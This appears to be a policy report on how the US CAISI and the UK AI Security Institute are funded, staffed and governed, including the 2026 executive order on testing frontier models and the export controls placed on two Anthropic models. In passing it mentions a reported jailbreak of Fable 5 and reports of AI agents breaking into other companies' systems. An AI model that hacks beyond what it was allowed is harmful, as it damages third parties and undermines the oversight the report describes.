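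The figures for the first three years come from FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The third is given as "up to" an amount because the spending agreement set only a maximum for the centre, so NIST could have given it less. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the agreement, which set a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research as a whole. But the agreement also barred agencies from cutting a listed programme without the consent of the appropriations committees, which gave the centre a little protection until the year ended. The money came in the same package of bills that kept the Chemical Safety Board open.

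A flat budget also buys less each year, while the number of models and the range of dangerous skills to test for have grown. The British institute's budget is about eight times as large.

For fiscal 2027 the president asked Congress to more than halve NIST's budget, from $1.85 billion to $854 million. About two thirds of the reduction came from one-off projects that members of Congress had added the year before, but he also wanted to cut quantum research, biotechnology and several other programmes. The only programme increase in NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* is $16 million for the centre, on top of a base that NIST puts at $11 million. Of the new money, $11 million would pay for rapid testing and $5 million for research and published evaluations. With the increase, NIST expected to publish eight test reports on frontier models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve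 in 2029 instead of five.

The administration took "safety" out of the centre's name but also tried to more than double its budget. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". OpenAI has also asked for more money for the centre. A developer may well prefer one competent federal tester to different requirements in every state.

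None of this had produced new money by early December. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) describes the talks on 2027 spending as stalled, with a deadline of December 11. When Congress misses such a deadline, it usually passes temporary funding at roughly the previous year's level, which would leave the centre without the money to fill its new posts.

### How many testers $10 million pays for

NIST does not publish a separate staff figure for the centre. NIST's AI programme had 93 posts in fiscal 2026, equivalent to 82 full-time staff, and the centre accounts for about a fifth of the programme's funding. Longterm Wiki counts six technical teams at the centre as of April 2026, including ones for agent security, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological risks.

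NIST had to list the salary of each new post in the 2027 request, so the cost of a technical employee can be estimated. Of the 34 posts, 29 are technical, such as AI evaluation scientists and specialists in offensive hacking. Nineteen of these would pay $143,913 a year and ten would pay $169,279, an average of about $152,700. NIST expects benefits to add 37 per cent to its pay bill, which brings the cost of one technical employee to about $209,000.

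If the centre spent its entire $10 million on such people, it could employ about 48, but it also has to pay for computing, equipment, contractors and travel. Pay and benefits take up only 32 per cent of the money in the planned expansion. The same share of the existing budget would be about $3.2 million, enough for 15 technical employees, or two or three for each of the six teams. The real number could be higher, since the centre may spend less on equipment than the expansion would, or borrow staff whom NIST pays from other parts of its budget.

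Pay at the developers is harder to estimate because much of it comes as shares. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic commonly advertised research engineer jobs with base salaries above $300,000. If a comparable person costs a developer, say, $500,000 a year in total, the $3.2 million would pay for six people instead of 15. It would pay for about ten at $300,000 each, and three at $1 million. At $500,000, someone who chose the centre over a developer would give up about $350,000 a year in pay.

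Kratsios's answer is to recruit people for "tours of duty", a year or two in government before they go back to industry. That makes the low salary easier to accept. It also means that many testers would expect to work next for the companies whose models they are testing.

### The directors and the hiring dilemma

Kelly, the first director, came from an economic policy post in Biden's White House. She left in February 2025, a few weeks after the change of president, and later took a job at Anthropic.

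In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, as the centre's director. The White House had him removed within days, when it realised where he had worked before, according to a Washington Post report that MeriTalk cites. His removal shows how little control the department had over the appointment.

His successor, Chris Fall, had a very different background. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, worked for years at the Office of Naval Research, and then spent three years as a vice president of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Jamie Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reports that an unnamed department official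 said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary.

Arvind Raman, the director of NIST and a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then took over as acting director. Officials said in July that they expected to name a permanent director within weeks. They had not done so by November 8, when ABC News published the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

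Burns's case shows why this job is so difficult to fill. Most people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at one of the few companies that build them. The centre works with five of these companies: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI. A director from one of them brings knowledge that the centre badly needs, but the other four may doubt that their models will be treated equally. A director from government or a university would avoid this problem, but would have to rely on others to judge whether a test was any good.

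The worry about conflicts of interest is reasonable, but federal ethics rules already address it. Officials may not make decisions that affect their own investments, and for a year they must generally stay out of matters involving a former employer unless their agency gives permission. Burns could have sold any shares and left decisions about Anthropic to a deputy. The White House seems more likely to have objected to Anthropic in particular than to have judged these safeguards too weak for the head of the centre. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models, and in June the Commerce Department temporarily restricted exports of the models.

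Whatever the reason, it will have made other candidates warier. An engineer who leaves an AI developer usually gives up unvested shares. She might do that for two years of public service, but probably not for a job she could lose within days because the White House dislikes her former employer.

Departures are also a risk, because a tester who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to avoid offending it. Nothing suggests that Kelly went easy on Anthropic while she was director. Longer waiting periods before such moves might reduce this risk, but they would make it even harder to recruit.

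### The bills to make the centre permanent

Congress first considered writing the centre into law in 2024. Committees in both chambers approved bills, but neither became law before that Congress ended. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who sponsored the House bill, tried again in 2026 with several proposals. One is the American Leadership in AI Act, H.R. 8516, which he and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced in April and which combines more than 20 earlier proposals. The bill's text, as posted on Bill Sponsor, would have NIST set up the centre "subject to the availability of appropriations".

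All these bills authorise spending up to a certain amount for a purpose, but the centre would still need Congress to appropriate the money every year.

#### H.R. 9363

Obernolte's narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, deals only with the centre. He introduced it on June 18, 2026, and the House science committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. That is twice the current budget, but $7 million less than the president requested for 2027.

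The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version the committee worked from, would require the commerce secretary to establish the centre within NIST under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A secretary could then no longer close it, and the law would set its main tasks. The director would take part in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The secretary would also have to report to Congress every year on the centre's budget, goals and staff shortages.

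The bill would partly solve the pay problem. The secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil-service rules and pay them up to the vice president's official salary, which is a little under $300,000. That is nearly twice the average technical salary in NIST's request, but well below the $500,000 assumed above for a developer.

The bill would leave the secretary much control over the centre. The secretary would appoint the director without Senate confirmation. The director would have no fixed term, and the bill sets no limit on dismissal, so it would not have protected Burns. The secretary would also decide how many people to employ, and so could shrink the centre without abolishing it, as the defence secretary did with the Pentagon's test office. The bill also lets the secretary study whether the centre should leave NIST and become a separate agency of the department.

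All testing agreements would be voluntary, so developers would keep control of access, and the centre would have no power to make or enforce rules. It could not publish a company's information without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities, even if a test revealed a serious danger. These protections should make developers more willing to cooperate. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to. The design is close to what Moe's theory of agency design predicts, a secure organisation with weak powers, although there is little sign that opponents forced it on the sponsors. Obernolte himself wanted more money for the centre, and the companies already take part voluntarily.

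The centre would also not be fully permanent, because the section that creates it would expire five years after enactment. The study by Boin and colleagues found that such clauses made no detectable difference, but the centre's supporters would still need to win a new vote in about 2031 or 2032.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called his own bill's funding "insufficient" at the committee meeting and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million a year. He withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill's progress. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit of 15 experts. The amendments that passed gave the centre more work but no more money. According to the House Science Committee's *Full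 Committee Markup*, one covered standards for AI agents, another added research on how to explain and interpret models, and a third required the centre to follow trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own.

The full House had not voted on the bill by early December. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action after the committee vote.

#### The Great American AI Act

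Two weeks before he introduced H.R. 9363, Obernolte published a much larger draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a text of nearly 270 pages that would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from fiscal 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget. Like the smaller bill, the draft would allow higher pay for technical experts.

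At the same proportions as in the earlier estimate, $100 million would pay for about 150 technical staff at ordinary federal salaries. The centre's guidelines would still be voluntary, but the draft would require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, which H.R. 9363 does not. The funding would last only three years, half as long as under H.R. 9363, so the centre's supporters would soon have to ask for more.

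The controversy was over other parts of the draft, not the clauses on the centre. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of frontier models. Cybersecurity Dive reports that AI safety advocates, labour groups and Democrats objected to this, while some Republicans thought the draft's own regulation would hold back innovation. The sponsors gave the centre a chance of much more money by including it in a larger package, but they also made its future depend on a dispute about state law that has little to do with testing.

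In July the draft became a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that on November 19 Trahan proposed a compromise that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal ones, but that she had not yet published the text. Five days later the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Obernolte still hoped to pass the July bill before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, and that the bill still included $100 million a year for the centre.

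Any bill not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects them to press for legislation on the safety of frontier models. They might well add conditions that H.R. 9363 leaves out, such as compulsory testing or a duty to publish. President Trump would then have to sign a law giving the centre more independence from his own commerce secretary, or Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto.

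## The US testing centre against the security agencies and the White House

In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, was still the federal government's main tester of frontier models. It had just signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed testing in classified facilities. The centre announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The department removed the announcement from its website the same month, on White House instructions.

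The White House had become interested in testing largely because of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In April, a preview version of the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Because this skill can be used both to repair software and to break into it, the security agencies had a good claim to the testing that Commerce had been doing.

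### The June order, step by step

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that puts the treasury, defence and homeland security secretaries jointly in charge of testing frontier models. The defence secretary acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The homeland security secretary acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. The order does not mention the centre, and the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, is only one of several people the three secretaries must consult.

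The three had 60 days to develop classified tests of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model is over that threshold. He must consult the national cyber director (the president's adviser on computer security), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials. Commerce is not on this second list.

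In the same 60 days, the three had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before sending the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids or banks. The government helps choose these partners, which may get the model well before the public does. An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access, and an early unsigned version would have made the review compulsory.

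Under the last clause on testing, nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for a new model. But the words "in this section" restrict that clause to one section of one order, and another clause preserves every department's existing legal powers. The Commerce Department already had wide powers over exports, and it used them ten days later.

The order covers only computer security, though the centre had also been testing whether models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Because the framework is voluntary, the government did not have to publish a draft, take public comments or defend the result in court, as an agency usually must when it makes a binding rule. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing this process.

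### The halt in publishing

In the week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries the report, describes the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Some other officials were angry because they thought the order gave a new group the work the centre was already doing. A national security memorandum published at about the same time named security officials in its section on AI threats and left the centre out.

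The centre kept testing models and sharing its results inside the government. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied that carrying out the president's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work, but she did not explain why the reports had to stop.

Secrecy can be justified for some test results, since a detailed account of what a model can break into may help attackers. But this applies only weakly to much of what the centre had published, such as comparisons of Chinese models that anyone can download. The explanation also should have stopped applying in early August, when the White House announced that the framework was complete, but in November the centre was still not publishing evaluations.

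### How two Anthropic models went off the market

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that cited national security and barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so it cut off everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

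The department did not publish its legal reasoning. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks it most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law's regulations, the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before.

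The law probably does not reach this far. A customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the model, which stays on the developer's servers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet, and in January the House passed a bill to extend the controls to such use. Rozenshtein suggests that dangerous answers from a model might themselves count as controlled technology. An essay in the Harvard Law Review objects that the letter required a licence for the two models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

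The two sides also disagreed about the facts. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reportedly told Bessent about a jailbreak in Fable 5, a way to get round its safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. According to IAPP, a senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls.

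A government testing body could have helped to settle this dispute. The centre seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the evaluations had little influence, even though the centre belongs to the department that sent the letter. By that account, the decision resulted from a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Sacks, Bessent and several business leaders. Because the centre no longer published its results, outsiders could not check either side's claims against them.

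White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get round the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. On June 26 the department let about 100 vetted American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30, after 18 days, it lifted all the controls. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. He added that the department could bring the restrictions back.

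### GPT-5.6 and the pressure to take part

OpenAI had been showing its GPT-5.6 models to the government for about a month and planned to release them to everyone in late June. On June 26, at the government's request, it released them to about 20 companies instead. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each participant, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The administration approved a broad release on July 8.

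No law required OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight, and a delay of a few weeks would do less harm. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) asks how voluntary the review can be when export controls may follow. The Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the review is voluntary in name only, and that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. Dean Ball, who wrote much of the administration's own AI Action Plan and was about to join OpenAI, complained that the requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself".

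The case for calling it licensing is not conclusive. The department used the controls against only one company, reportedly had no plans to use them on comparable models from others, and withdrew them in less than three weeks. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, developers can find a refusal too risky even if they don't expect a ban every time. They also lack the protections a normal licensing law would give, such as published standards, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal.

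Anthropic's experience also weakens the incentive to work with the centre in particular. The company had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government and others for weeks before the launch, but this did not prevent the ban. A developer might reasonably conclude that it should put less effort into satisfying the testers and more into good relations with the officials who can send such a letter. Anthropic had bad relations with some of them because of a legal dispute with the Pentagon. When the order came out, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had warned that the government's say over early access could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration.

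### A framework nobody outside may read

The White House finished the framework by its deadline but did not publish it. The order had made the benchmarks and the threshold secret, but not the framework. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Companies discussed the text at a meeting in early August, where officials did not let them scan or photograph it, according to *Scoop* (Axios, September 9, 2026).

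Some of its content leaked. Axios' *Scoop* (August 4, 2026) reports that it covers only closed models, which their developers do not offer for download, and only those with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. It defines neither term clearly. The government must keep a model it is reviewing in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from various parts of the administration do the review, and no single agency is in charge. The centre has a role, but the available accounts do not say how its findings are weighed against the NSA's.

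The secrecy makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for a decision. If the government delays a model, outsiders cannot tell whether it failed a test, which agency objected, or whether a competitor with the same result got different treatment. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the document under freedom-of-information rules and sued in September to enforce the request. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) asked whether it even allows developers to share models with foreign governments.

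### Gold Eagle and the Super Intelligence Force

The June order also created a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. AI can now find flaws faster than people can repair them, and several organisations may waste effort by scanning the same program. Gold Eagle is supposed to collect reports of flaws, confirm them, decide which are most urgent and get patches to the people who need them. It deals with flaws in ordinary software, whereas the centre tests AI models.

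The Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Steptoe lists its members under the order as the treasury, defence and homeland security secretaries, the national cyber director and the heads of the NSA and CISA. Companies that run critical infrastructure and groups that maintain open-source software take part voluntarily. The Treasury is an unusual host for a technical service, but Bessent had led the administration's response to Mythos. The White House (2026) described Gold Eagle as using "existing authorities and resources", so it started without its own law or appropriation, and a later president could easily close it.

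The Super Intelligence Force came out of a different problem. In late September, after reports that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, the heads of the main AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They promised to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from hacking in unintended ways. The government has not said how it will check that they keep these promises. A few days later President Trump announced the force. It has four leaders:

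- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump also named as his AI czar
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office

They report directly to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times. Their job is to coordinate federal work on AI to keep the United States ahead, and to manage the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. They don't test models themselves, but their access to the president means they can easily influence what the testing agencies do, and none of the four is from the Commerce Department.

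### Reporting to the White House

On October 12, 2026, the news website The Information reported that the administration would move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Kratsios, the president's science adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an unnamed White House official, who said poor coordination with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier. If so, the White House was helping to run the centre before the June order, though the Commerce official had a reason to describe the loss of control as an invitation.

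The Associated Press followed on November 8 with a story that ABC News published. Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect people still working there, said officials at the centre had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the centre no longer published its evaluations.

Critics quoted by the news agency fear that the White House could alter or bury findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Nobody has produced evidence that officials changed a result, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing while the evaluations stay secret. The people running the tests also know that their new supervisors work for a president who has called warnings about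 AI a hoax.

Others think the change could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The added prominence is plausible. In June the centre had some of the best technical staff in Washington, but the people deciding about Fable and Mythos could ignore them. Staff who work beside Kratsios and Cairncross may at least be present for the next such decision. Extra money from the change is more speculative, since the administration had asked Congress to more than double the centre's budget months before the reported move. Losing three senior people could also hurt a small centre if they work on White House business instead of running tests.

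An informal arrangement is risky even for those who welcome it. It gives the centre no right to be heard, so a new adviser could stop consulting it, and it leaves no clear record of who asked for a test or saw the result. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the centre. In its statement, it referred to the Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that the president had commissioned from his council of science advisers.

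### Three designs for Congress

Several members of Congress want to replace these improvised arrangements with a law. Their proposals differ most in who would do the testing.

#### The National Security Agency

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the rules and the NSA would review the models. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a powerful new model, along with information on training, safety tests and release plans. The agency would then have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to check whether the model enables serious cyberattacks or helps with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. In general, the developer could release the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, but it could also release the model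 if the government missed its deadline. According to MeriTalk, Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations are useful but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

The NSA knows more about hacking than any civilian agency and already handles secrets of this kind. It is less clearly suited to judging biological risks. It also has a conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones. If a model reveals a flaw in software that a foreign government uses, the agency may prefer to keep the flaw secret and exploit it.

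#### A Commerce centre

Obernolte's H.R. 9363 would keep testing voluntary and write the existing centre into law. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, supports this approach, arguing that the centre already tests models before release and that a government that can hold models back may use that power to demand political concessions. Other proposals would go further. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wants NIST to lead a process for testing and verifying models. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. That power could give developers a strong reason to cooperate with the centre, but it would also make the same department responsible for testing and punishment.

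#### An independent commission

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, favours an independent commission similar to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan has proposed an independent AI safety agency. The nuclear commission has five members, no more than three from one party, who serve five-year terms. Nobody may build a commercial reactor without its permission. Congress created it in the 1970s because its predecessor had both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. The centre has a milder form of the same problem because it both tests American models and opposes foreign rules on them.

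Critics usually object that such a commission would slow the industry down. The nuclear commission took more than three years to review one small reactor design from NuScale, and a wait like that would make most AI models obsolete before their release. Supporters can answer that high construction costs also explain why the United States has built so few reactors. They can add that Congress could give an AI commission a short deadline, as the American AI Security Act would do for the NSA. The commission would still need to recruit enough experts to meet that deadline.

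| Design | Expertise | Secrecy | Publication | Exposure to one administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA review | Strongest on hacking | Cleared staff and secure facilities already in place | Least likely | High: the agency is part of the Pentagon |
| Commerce centre | Covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, but with few staff | Can test in classified facilities | Possible, as before June 2026 | High now; a statute would prevent simple closure |
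| Independent commission | Would have to hire from scratch | Would need clearances and facilities | Most likely, if the law requires reasoned decisions | Lower, but the president could probably dismiss its members |

A commission would be less independent than its supporters might expect. It would issue or refuse permits, which is clearly executive power under *Trump v. Slaughter*, so fixed terms would probably not protect its members from dismissal. President Trump had already dismissed a nuclear commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. A commission could still offer a vote by several members, some of them from the other party, and a public record of their reasons. This would make quiet interference harder, though a president could still replace members whose votes he or she disliked.

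Congress could also combine the designs, for example by having the NSA run the secret hacking tests while the centre handles biological risks and publishes what it safely can. The choice of agency may matter less than the rules on what happens after a test. The Center for American Progress wants any order restricting a model to come with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn it. A company in Anthropic's position would then at least learn the government's evidence and could challenge it in court.

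## The UK institute: how it obtained money, staff and standing

Britain's testing body is far better funded than the US centre, but it too has no law establishing it. Ministers created it. Even so, it has outlasted two prime ministers, the Conservative government that founded it and the department that housed it.

### From task force to institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced the Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023. That year Sunak also met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. After some polite talk about economic opportunities, he surprised them by asking why they had signed a declaration that compared the risks of AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war, according to a TIME article carried by Magzter. Sunak remembers them saying that the pace of development surprised even them, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking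 in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report in The Indian Express.

In its first 11 weeks, the task force recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge and set up an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. By the end of October it had also hired people from OpenAI and tripled the capacity of its research team, according to the AI Security Institute's own timeline.

On November 2, 2023, during the summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned the task force into the AI Safety Institute. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), the technology secretary called this a move to "a more permanent structure". But the founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was a policy paper that later governments did not have to follow.

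The institute became a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It took over the task force's research and testing, while other teams in the department continued to look for uses for AI in public services and strengthen the British AI industry, so the testers did not also have to promote the technology. Under its founding paper, the institute would not be a regulator, certify models as safe or be responsible for release decisions. These limits helped the institute get developers to cooperate, which no law required them to do.

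### The money and the years it covers

British financial years run from April to March. The figures in the table's two middle rows come from the research budget that DSIT (2025) published in October.

| Sum | Period | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | From 2023, with no end date stated | Initial investment in the task force |
| £66 million | 2025–26 | One year's budget |
| £240 million | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Four years at £60 million each |
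| £120 million | Not stated | Addition announced in October 2026 |

The founding paper promised the institute yearly funding at the task force's 2024–25 level until the end of the decade, if it could show that it still needed that much. This promise was separate from the first £100 million, which was neither a yearly budget nor a grant for the whole decade.

The £240 million that the government announced in the June 2025 spending review is the institute's total budget for the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30. This is a small cut, from £66 million to £60 million a year, though DSIT describes it in a footnote as enough to maintain current operations. If prices rise by 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy what about £55 million bought in 2025–26, which is 16 per cent less than the institute had then. Because the announcement came in 2025, press accounts often treat the £240 million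 as money the institute received that year. Mint, for example, mentions £240 million "in 2025" and then an annual budget of about £66 million, as if the institute had both.

The New York Times report gives another figure, £360 million, without stating the period it covers. This equals the £240 million plus the £120 million, but the report appeared five months before the government announced the £120 million. The figure may include money from earlier years.

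The extra £120 million ends the budget squeeze, though it is unclear for how long. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) allots the money to testing, research and the development of technical standards but does not state which years it covers. It does give a three-year period for a smaller grant to the AI Economics Institute. If the £120 million also covers three years from April 2027, the AI Security Institute's budget will rise to £100 million a year. If the institute has to spend it all in one year, its budget will be £180 million that year and then fall back to £60 million, which would be much less useful for hiring people.

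The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the package with growing concern over security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. The technology industry also wanted the increase. In its budget submission, the trade association techUK had asked for more money for the institute, and it counts the result as a win in *Budget Bytes*. Companies may value good testing, and a well-funded tester that cannot give them orders also suits them better than a regulator would.

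The institute has computing power that does not appear in its budget. The founding paper gave it priority access to the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI in Bristol. The institute says on its website that the computing programmes it can use are worth more than £1.5 billion. That figure covers national facilities it shares with other researchers, so adding it to the £60 million would overstate the institute's resources.

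### Hiring faster than the civil service normally can

One of the institute's advertisements, DSIT's *Research Scientist*, offered a salary of £85,000 plus a pension contribution of £24,624, about 29 per cent of the salary. Staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000), which is more than the US centre plans to pay its best-paid new specialists but far less than developers pay. The New York Times reports that many staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars to do a government "tour of duty".

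Civil service hiring was also too slow for the people the institute wanted, who were used to starting a job about a week after applying. British civil servants normally get their posts through open competition, which takes much longer. The law allows the Civil Service Commission, which independently regulates these appointments, to make exceptions when the needs of the service justify them. DSIT argued that the institute had to start work quickly and that nobody elsewhere in government had the skills it needed.

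The Civil Service Commission normally considers such exceptions individually, but for the institute it tried out "class approvals", which allowed a small number of appointments within agreed limits on the type of role and the method of selection. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews, and the institute had to report on how it used the approvals. The commission monitored the results, raised the department's allowance and then offered class approvals to other organisations, according to its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). It also publishes the exceptions it approves for senior posts. The institute's exemption covers hiring methods but not pay.

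The institute had more than 30 technical staff in May 2024, when it also announced an office in San Francisco, close to the main American developers and their employees. By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff by its own count, which excludes its policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times, however, puts the total staff at roughly 100. The figure of about 200 that minister Saqib Bhatti gave Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bhatti, 2024) is older and covers both the institute and the department's whole AI policy directorate.

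Turnover is harder to measure. The exceptions are meant for fixed periods, and people on a tour of duty expect to leave, so regular departures are part of the design. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, is now founding an AI company in San Francisco. The founding paper also mentioned secondments, in which a company or charity temporarily lends an employee to the institute, and included thanks to the organisations that had already shown interest.

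The institute's leadership has been more stable than the US centre's. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, led the task force and has chaired the institute since it opened. Oliver Ilott, a civil servant, was its first director. Adam Beaumont, previously the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, was running it by December 2025 and was still interim director in May 2026. Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance team, became chief technology officer in 2024 and later also advised Prime Minister Keir Starmer on AI. Her second job gave the institute direct access to the prime minister's office without going through its department.

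### From "safety" to "security"

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025. The most obvious change was that the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of a House of Commons committee that other programmes in his department were dealing with these subjects.

He also gave the institute new work. A criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office to study how people use AI for crimes such as fraud and the production of child sexual abuse images. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers let people download them. He kept its research on loss of control, the danger that people can no longer restrain an AI system, and wrote that the government must not ignore it.

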